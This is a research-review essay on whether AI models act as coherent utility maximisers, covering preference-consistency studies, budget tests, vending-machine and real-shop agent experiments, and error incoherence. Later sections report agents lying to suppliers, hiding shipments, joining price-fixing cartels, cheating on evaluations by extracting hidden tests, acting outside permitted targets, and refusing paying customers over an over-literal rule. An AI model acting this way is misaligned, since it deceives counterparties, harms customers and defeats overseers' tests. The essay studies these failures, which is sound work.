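When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they cut it to $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A. They therefore average its answers over both orders of the options, which makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices considerably better.

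The example doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a preference gap. If the model kept answering "A" at $3,100 and $4,000, that would look more like a preference gap, as with the town's AI that couldn't rank a painting against a playground.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that was never there. Suppose a model compares three options in two sets of questions:

| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
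|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In the second set, the cycle runs in the other direction. Yet the averages rank X first, Y second and Z third.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar pattern in five models, including GPT-5.2. They asked which of two moral violations was worse, drawing on seven kinds, such as disloyalty and physical harm. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven kinds. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 400. GPT-5.2's choices were the most consistent, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

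But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-mildest in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a ranking without cycles, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the result from any single set.

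An averaged utility function can still help predict a model's average answer across many differently worded questions, but it predicts a single answer poorly if that answer depends on which option comes first. Wasson and colleagues also did not let any model reason before answering, which may have made the results worse.

### Making an option better

Suppose a model prefers a plain park to a library, the library to a park with trees, and the park with trees to the plain park. These preferences form a cycle. A researcher can look for such cycles by improving one option and leaving the other unchanged.

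Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list. They wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of comparisons on average. The models mostly knew which versions were better, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when shown two versions side by side.

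The pass rate is hard to interpret. If a model had even odds of choosing each of two parks over the library, and its answers were independent, it would by chance choose the better park less often than the worse one in about 44% of such comparisons. But Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most randomness, and the models usually gave the same answer nearly every time, so chance probably explains only some of the failures. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that always chose the library would pass. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from the worst version to the best, which may have helped it get the highest score.

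| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, letting a model reason helped more reliably than making it bigger, though reasoning made GLM-4.5 worse. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This test therefore doesn't clearly show the trend with scale that *Utility Engineering* reported. That study included some very weak models, so part of its trend may come from models learning to understand the questions. Among models that all understand them, the trend could be much weaker.

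Results also differed by subject. Models with reasoning passed an average of 89% of comparisons about life and species, but 39% of those about personal freedom. Still, knowing how attractive a version was helped predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the version and one in which it didn't, the fitted formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% for a formula fitted to shuffled versions. So the fitted values indicate the general direction of a model's choices but are unreliable for small differences.

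### Risk and delay

A 10% chance of $100 pays $10 on average, but many people would rather take $5 for certain. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on choices like this and on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering broke the axioms less often.

Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. It switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure amount. It took stated probabilities at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. These choices fit a utility function in which every dollar adds the same amount of utility. An AI that chose this way with a company's money would trade the company's entire $1 million budget for an even chance of $2.1 million or nothing, which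 few owners would want.

That function changed with the prompt. When the researchers told Qwen3 to be fearful, it stopped gambling altogether, even when the odds were very good. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one. That preference alone could mean that the model put the unknown chance below 50%. But if it still preferred the known chance after the winning and losing results were swapped, no single probability would explain both choices, because an event and its opposite can't both be less than 50% likely.

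*Artificial Finance* (2025) reports that language models often follow expected-value logic, but that when choosing between earlier and later payments, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and two other models gave answers implying that money is worth more the later it arrives. A utility function can represent that preference, but the preference makes little economic sense when money received today can be saved.

Mazeika and colleagues found a different pattern in GPT-4o. Its answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of years it must wait. It takes $100 now over $150 in a year, because the delayed $150 is worth only $75 to it. It also prefers $150 in 11 years to $100 in ten, but once ten years have passed, it will want to switch. Hyperbolic curves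 fitted more capable models better, so greater capability might make models less consistent over time in this way. However, the researchers asked about delays from a single starting date and did not observe a model reversing its choice.

### Whether a preferred prize produces better work

If a model's utilities guide what it does, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman gave their seven models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, framed as competitions. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which was one the model had ranked near either the top or the bottom of its list. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for.

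| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize, against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced clearly better work, so they had room to improve. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason only on the essay task, where it made no difference.

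A maximiser might ignore the prizes because it doesn't believe the sponsor exists. But the models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so they didn't ignore the stated consequences completely. Training to avoid anything harmful could explain that even if the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Either way, utilities that predicted 94.4% of choices between outcomes were no use for predicting how well the models would write when those outcomes were the prizes.

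Models' preferences may predict other behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

AI agents also need to represent other people's preferences. If a model estimates that a window seat is worth $20 to a traveller, it should normally recommend paying a $15 surcharge for one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a stable utility function measured in dollars can reproduce models' average judgments of this kind, and finds those judgments inconsistent. Because of such inconsistency, an agent with stable goals of its own could still spend a client's money badly.

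### The budget test

Economists have a test that uses purchases instead of stated preferences. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend in each of two weeks:

| | Apple | Pastry | Purchase | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pastries | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pastries | £8 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had £2 left for more food. If more of each good is always better, choosing the first basket means it has the higher utility. By the same reasoning, the choice in week 2 means the second basket has the higher utility. Both can't be true, so no utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits these purchases.

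If the shopper had bought four apples and three pastries in week 1 and three apples and four pastries in week 2, the choices would not have conflicted. Each basket would have cost £11 in the other week, which was more than the shopper could afford.

With more purchases, a conflict can also run through a chain of baskets. By Afriat's theorem, if there are no such conflicts, some utility function that values more of every good fits all the purchases. Economists use an efficiency score to measure how far a set of purchases is from meeting this condition. The score is roughly the largest share of each budget that can be counted without creating a conflict. In the example, the rejected basket costs £8 out of a £10 budget, so the score is 0.8. A score of 1 generally means that the purchases are consistent.

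*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5, with 25 decisions in each of four areas: risk, delay, food and sharing money. *Revealed Rationality* notes that the average score in every area was above 0.997, higher than human subjects achieved in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on later models, which divided 100 points between two accounts or between themselves and another person.

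| | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People (range of averages across studies) | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

These scores are impressive, and random allocations did much worse, but very simple rules also get a perfect score. A model scores 1 if it always puts 50 points in each account, or if it always puts all 100 in the account with the better rate. In the first case it behaves as if it maximises the product of the two payoffs, and in the second as if it maximises their sum. An observer would need to know which of these a model maximises to predict anything about its spending. Most of these tests also involve only two goods, and *Revealed Rationality* suggests that tests with more goods could be more demanding.

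The role a prompt assigns can also affect a model's choices. When Wang and colleagues gave models roles such as mathematician, the models' efficiency scores hardly changed, but occupations did change their choices in games about sharing and risk. A model can therefore be consistent within each role and have a different utility function in each. *Revealed Rationality* cites a conflicting result by Wen (2025), in which roles such as biotechnology expert made models substantially less consistent. Llama and Qwen also scored lower when all 25 questions came in one prompt or when they had to pick from a list, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores held up in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

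These budget results are for models released between 2023 and early 2025. The studies of stated choices include models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from the first half of 2026, but none includes the strongest models available in December 2026. Zhou and Ackerman left out the best models of their own time because of the cost. Anyone who expects the most capable systems to come closest to having a single utility function is therefore extrapolating from weaker models and from trends that differ between tests.

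## How AI agents manage money and other limited resources

A language model can pass the budget test on single purchases by following a very simple rule. Running a business for months is harder, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, and a mistake one month can leave the shelves empty the next. If an AI agent runs a business as an efficient maximiser would, the last dollar it puts into each use should bring in about the same extra profit. It should also refuse any deal sure to lose money, and stop looking for a better deal once the search costs more than it is likely to save.

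### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a helper agent when to refill the machine's 12 slots. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The longest run covered 222 simulated days. The score was the model's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

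One way to check whether a model is maximising profit is to look at the prices it sets. The simulator gives each product a normal price, a normal number of sales, and a rate at which sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a can costs $1 wholesale, ten people a day buy it at $2, and each 10-cent increase loses one daily buyer while each 10-cent cut gains one.

| Price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit |
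|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 15 | $7.50 |
| $2.00 | 10 | $10.00 |
| $2.50 | 5 | $7.50 |

GPT-4o mini behaved more like a shop that charges $1.50 than one that charges the profit-maximising price of $2. It sold an average of 473 items per run, against 344 for a person who tried the task, but it ended with $582 and the person with $844. It more likely never found out how much customers would pay, which takes some experimenting with prices, than valued sales for their own sake.

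Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. Each model had five runs and the person had one.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

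Sonnet beat the person on average, but in one run it sold nothing. The simulator adds random noise to sales, so even a perfect maximiser's results would vary a little, but it wouldn't stop selling while it still had money and customers.

Most of the collapses began with the same small error. The model told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, but the goods arrived later that day. A person would have tried again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as theft. Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action on one second's notice over goods the supplier had delivered. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

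It is simpler to say that the models lost track of the facts and then based later decisions on the mistake than to say that they were maximising. One could describe some of this as maximising, since ordering more crisps gains nothing if the business really has failed. But a maximiser with even a slight doubt would have looked in the storeroom again, which would have taken Sonnet a few simulated minutes.

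Full memory alone doesn't explain why the agents lost track. Each agent could see its most recent 30,000 tokens (words or word-fragments), and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after filling that space. Agents with 60,000 tokens also did worse than agents with 10,000. This result fits the utility model poorly, because an ideal maximiser could ignore any extra memory and so would never do worse with it.

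Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. A maximiser would owe a fixed fee whatever it sold, so removing the fee shouldn't change its prices or orders, and should help only by letting the business survive longer. Sales didn't rise, but the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day and pass up profitable sales, which a maximiser wouldn't do.

### Where the strongest models stand

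The models in that first test are now old. Andon Labs has since released a harder version of its test, *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a full simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts.

Newer models do much better. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported in mid-November that Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest average balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for several other models. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

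| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

These models turned $500 into several thousand dollars by buying low and selling high, but they fell far short of the best available plan. Andon Labs finds that the best models are good at getting low prices and now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. On average, every model in the 2025 test eventually stopped selling. Scores still vary between runs, with a margin of about 7% either way for GPT-6 Astra and 19% for Opus 5.

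Fable 5.2 scored low even though it recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a normal price and a rate at which sales fell as the price rose. A maximiser could have used that knowledge to set better prices. According to 新智元, however, Fable suspected that suppliers and customers were part of a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same goods.

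Fable's suspicions were partly correct, because some suppliers in the simulation do cheat or go out of business. It may therefore have been a maximiser with pessimistic beliefs about suppliers. Suppose Fable paid the whole 40% extra to order in small, perfectly safe amounts, while a supplier might keep the money for a large order and send nothing. Paying $1.40 for a can instead of $1 would then make sense only if Fable expected more than about 29% of large orders never to arrive. An observer could test this by asking Fable how often it expected suppliers not to deliver. Andon Labs thinks that caution was only part of the problem and that Fable also had trouble keeping track of things.

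### Lying for a lower price

If the model's utility depended only on its final balance, we would also expect it to lie to suppliers and fix prices with rivals whenever either raised that balance.

Some models lie. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. But Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of them.

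In a version of the test where several models run machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept lying to suppliers. A function of the bank balance alone can't explain this behaviour unless lying happened to be profitable and collusion didn't. "Make money, but don't fix prices" is a short description that fits Opus 5.5 well, but nobody could have worked it out from the instructions or from Opus 5's behaviour without first observing Opus 5.5.

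### A real shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money in several different ways, and Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

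Some of Claudius's failures were ordinary pricing mistakes. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures* reports that it repeatedly set the wrong prices. This contradicts the prediction that it would maximise profit, but new human shopkeepers also misprice things, and a shopkeeper who doesn't look up the wholesale cost can easily sell below it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), mischievous employees talked the AI agent Claudius into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. If Claudius kept buying cubes for $60 and selling them for $40, ten employees buying one each could take $200 from it, and it would have agreed to every sale. This closely resembles a money pump, but requires no clever sequence of offers.

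Claudius may have given discounts because developers train these models to be helpful, so it tended to agree when somebody asked. The discounts would then go to whoever asked most persistently, which fits the story of employees egging it on. A defender of the utility model could argue instead that Claudius valued its customers' happiness and was paying $20 a time for it. That explanation fits less well, because Claudius should then have looked for the cheapest way to make people happy, and a pleased customer who never asked for a discount should have counted as much as one who pestered it.

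Claudius also made factual errors. It invented an account with the payment service Venmo, and on 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. No trade-off between money and goodwill explains these errors, which were failures of memory or confusion about what it was. A forecaster who knew its goals exactly would still not have predicted them.

Anthropic then tried newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London. MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, states that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI* reports that discounts fell by roughly 80% after Anthropic added the chief executive agent. A summary on MarketNews says that procedures and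 price checks helped more than pressure did.

If that is right, it is some evidence against the idea that Claudius was knowingly buying goodwill. A price check doesn't change an agent's goals, but it keeps a profit-seeking agent from selling a $60 cube for $40 by mistake. The evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic changed the models and the tools over the same period. The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the improved version, and that AI agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly for business.

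### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a test in which three AI models each started five businesses, with $1,000 of real money per business, and ran them on their own for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
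| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. The spending could still have been rational, because a maximiser may pay for some advertising to find out whether anyone wants its product. But with only three days left, a maximiser would have had little time to use what it learned, so it should have kept the experiment small and stopped quickly when the results were poor.

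Fable probably didn't stop spending soon enough. One of its businesses printed funeral programmes and took in $338. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the business's loss as $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $2.49 for every dollar of revenue. Another sold energy reports to builders, took in $316 and lost $134, so it spent about $1.42 per dollar of revenue. Each business had its own $1,000, and these figures are averages, whereas efficiency depends on what the last dollar spent brought in. The gap between the two is therefore weak evidence that Fable failed to equalise returns.

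Astra came first, and Andon Labs joked that it had won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. But Astra also turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours very literally, which would be odd for an agent trying to maximise profit. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. An agent that follows rules cautiously would have done all of these things, so Astra seems to have had different reasons from a profit maximiser, even though a profit maximiser might have aimed for the same small losses.

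### How much stock is enough

Many things are good only up to a point. A vending machine with no stock sells nothing, but a year's supply in the storeroom ties up money that could pay for something else. In Vending-Bench, a wider range of products also increases sales at first, but too many options reduce them. A sensible agent therefore needs to stop adding more once it has a moderate amount.

Sonnet's best run in the original test shows how this can go wrong. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new products instead of using what it had in storage, so its stock kept growing. Backlund and Petersson found from the records that it based its orders on what was in the machine and overlooked the storeroom. An observer might instead guess from the growing stock that Sonnet was maximising stock, and so predict that it would keep ordering even when the machine was full. An agent with the habit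 Backlund and Petersson found would stop ordering at that point, however little it had in storage.

If an agent with a balanced goal starts hoarding one resource without limit, its behaviour gives the utility model mixed support. The agent isn't maximising the function its developers intended, but it may be maximising a simpler one. An observer who identified that function early could use it to predict further hoarding. But if the agent kept its stock at a sensible level until June and started hoarding in July, no fixed function of stock and money alone will fit its behaviour both before and after the change.

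The business tests show no general tendency for agents to buy and spend more. Sonnet bought too much stock in 2025, but Fable 5.2 ordered too little at a time in 2026, and Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Vending-Bench 2 can test whether an agent cuts back when it should, because leftover stock is worth nothing when the year ends. A can that costs $1 and sells for $2 is worth buying in October, but not on the last night of the year, when there is no time left to sell it. A maximiser should therefore order less over the final weeks, while a model that merely copies shopkeepers would keep the shelves full.

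### Knowing when to stop searching

Agents also use tokens, computing time and tool calls such as web searches, all of which cost money. A year of Vending-Bench 2 cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated dollars were real, Opus 5.5 would be a poor choice because it cost more than Sol and earned less. Astra would be worth the extra $706 over Sol because it earned $1,087 more. The owner of the business chooses which model to use, but the agent has to decide when to stop.

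Suppose finishing a task is worth $5 and will cost another $1 of computing. An agent should continue only while its chance of success is above 20%. To follow this rule, it needs a fair idea of how much work is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can estimate this. At each step, the agent had to give lower and upper bounds on the budget it still needed, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish.

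Across five leading agents and four kinds of task, agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these estimates. The correlation was about 0.35, so task ability accounts for roughly 12% of the variation. This is some evidence against expecting capable agents to be careful with computing time automatically. Lin and colleagues also found that stopping early would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs.

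Those savings don't include the value lost by stopping runs that would have succeeded. If 40 of 100 runs fail at $2 each, early stopping saves between about $22 and $51. But if it also cuts off seven runs that would each have produced $10 of work, the owner loses $70, which is more than the savings. So an agent that keeps going too long may be acting reasonably when success is valuable and its estimates of whether a run will succeed are poor.

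After Lin and colleagues trained models on examples and then with reinforcement learning, the models stopped and raised alerts more reliably. This suggests that they were originally weak at this because most training rewards an agent for finishing and seldom penalizes it for using tokens. The result also fits the earlier point about currency trading and office buildings, that training removes waste mainly where waste affects the score.

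*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) limits both tool calls and tokens for agents that answer questions by searching. It adds a method for deciding how to spend the next unit of budget and, later, whether to revise the answer. The method helped, but by different amounts for different models and tasks, and it couldn't correct an agent that had followed the wrong trail of documents from the start. A bigger budget also didn't always improve the results. An ideal maximiser would never do worse with a bigger budget, so a model that reads ten more web pages and then abandons the right answer isn't behaving like one.

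### Exchange rates between searches and thinking

Hard limits change what a maximiser should do. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives agents separate limits on tool calls and tokens, and asks only for the most accurate answers within both. Leftover budget has no value, so an agent has no reason to stop while another search might help. But it still needs a consistent exchange rate between tokens and searches. Suppose an agent uses 5,000 tokens to avoid one search on one part of a question, then uses a search to save 1,000 tokens on another part. If it had done the reverse in both places, it would have used the same number of searches and 4,000 fewer tokens.

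*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) comes closer to a common unit by converting tokens and tool calls into money at providers' prices. If a search costs the same as 1,000 tokens, an efficient agent should use up to 1,000 more tokens of thinking to save a search. But the researchers used this rate to add up what different methods cost, and didn't infer it from the trade-offs the agents made.

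The business tests have the same gap. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer ones, including simulated supermarkets and online shops, and notes that they score agents mainly on how much money the agents end up with. Two agents can make very different trade-offs and both finish with $10,000, and a single lost delivery can leave an agent with less. None of these studies directly measures whether an agent applies one exchange rate across all its uses of money, searches and time.

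A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. An experimenter could give an agent two vending machines and one bank account, and work out from its orders in May how much profit it will give up at one machine to earn a dollar more at the other. The experimenter could then write down how that tradeoff predicts the agent will respond to a higher wholesale price for cola at one machine, and raise the price in June. An efficient agent would move its money until the last dollar spent at each machine earned the same profit. An agent that reorders whatever sold last week would take longer to respond to the price change.

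## Whether AI agents hold to a goal over long tasks

A utility function predicts an agent best if the agent keeps the same aim throughout a job and from one run to the next. In the vending-machine tests, however, the same model could make a good profit in one run and declare the business closed in another. It is unclear whether agents will become steadier as tasks get longer and models improve. If an agent fails because it is pursuing a wrong goal, an observer can try to work out that goal and predict the next failure, but no utility function will help much if the failures follow no pattern.

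### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ when it tries the same task repeatedly. Together they make up the error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total. Suppose two agents each estimate the length of a ten-metre wall many times:

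| | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Always 12 m | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second agent | 12 m or 8 m, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first agent resembles a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal, while the second resembles what Hägele and colleagues call a "hot mess", a system whose mistakes serve no goal.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on hard science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science questions, the leading models could give a probability for each option, so they didn't have to guess when they were unsure. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt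 passed.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. That might only mean that hard questions produce scattered answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

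Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, the settings that let them think for longer, errors became slightly less incoherent for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model thinks longer on attempts that have already gone wrong, which would link long reasoning to inconsistency without the reasoning causing it.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on the general-knowledge questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

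The researchers also trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, so the right goal is known exactly. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps. However, these networks chose their steps without any randomness, so the variance is between the endpoints they reached from different starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same task.

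One of the study's authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had already explored the idea in a 2023 survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the other six ranked it by coherence, which the survey explained partly as how well "a single fixed utility function" could account for an entity's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, partly because the groups were so small. People also know far more about what a politician or a university does than about what an ant does, so they have seen more of the contradictions.

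### What a share of error leaves out

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will resemble industrial accidents more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this inference less strongly than they might seem to.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large model has 1 for both. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, but the large model's answers are closer to the target on average and less scattered. Someone who predicted each model's answers by assuming that its goal is to answer correctly would be much more accurate for the large model.

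Bias also needn't come from a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a treaty may have the goal of answering correctly but have learned the wrong date. And a steady goal can lead to different behavior from run to run. A coding agent whose only goal is to make its tests pass might delete a failing test in one run and hard-code the expected answers in another.

Some recent failures look purposeful. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This behavior fits a model seeking a high score by any available means better than it fits a model acting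 incoherently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will act outside the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Suppose we score overstepping as 1 and staying within bounds as 0, which is the correct result. If Sol's chance of overstepping was 48% on every task, then

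bias² = 0.48² ≈ 0.23 and variance = 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25

so its error-incoherence would be 52%. If a model overstepped in only 1% of runs, the figure would be 99%, even if it planned each of those break-ins with great care. High error-incoherence means that an observer can't tell which runs will go wrong. It doesn't mean that the agent has no goal in the runs that do.

Hägele and colleagues accept part of this. They believe their tasks involved little conflict between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where such a conflict exists, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink. They see their results as a reason to work harder on the problems of badly chosen training goals and models that cheat to get reward.

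The method also needs a known right answer to measure bias, so on open-ended safety questions the researchers could measure only how much a model's answers varied. The same problem would arise with an AI that runs a school, because that job has no known right answer either.

A question that is hard for the 2025 models tested here may be easy for a model from late 2026, and bigger models were more consistent on easy questions. But people give better models harder jobs. Whether failures become more scattered in practice may therefore depend on whether jobs get harder faster than models improve.

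Agents can also correct some of their own inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size. If the second wall-measuring agent averaged four independent estimates, its variance would fall from 4 to 1. An agent can't average four attempts at selling a factory, because the first sale is final, but it could compare four plans before selling.

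### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent may fail because it can't do something or because it doesn't try very hard. The tests of goal-directedness that used a mouse and some cheese don't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do so by comparing a model's score with what its own abilities should allow:

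(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and the model should reach 18 cm if it fully uses its measured abilities. If it reaches 17 cm, it has gained 2 cm over random choices out of an expected 3 cm, so its goal-directedness on this task is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it fully uses them.

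Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs of each task. A single measurement of a block was typically off by around 10%, but the models could take any number of measurements. The researchers first asked each model to estimate one block's height, then to build a tower. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the tower task, where measuring was only one step. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without taking them.

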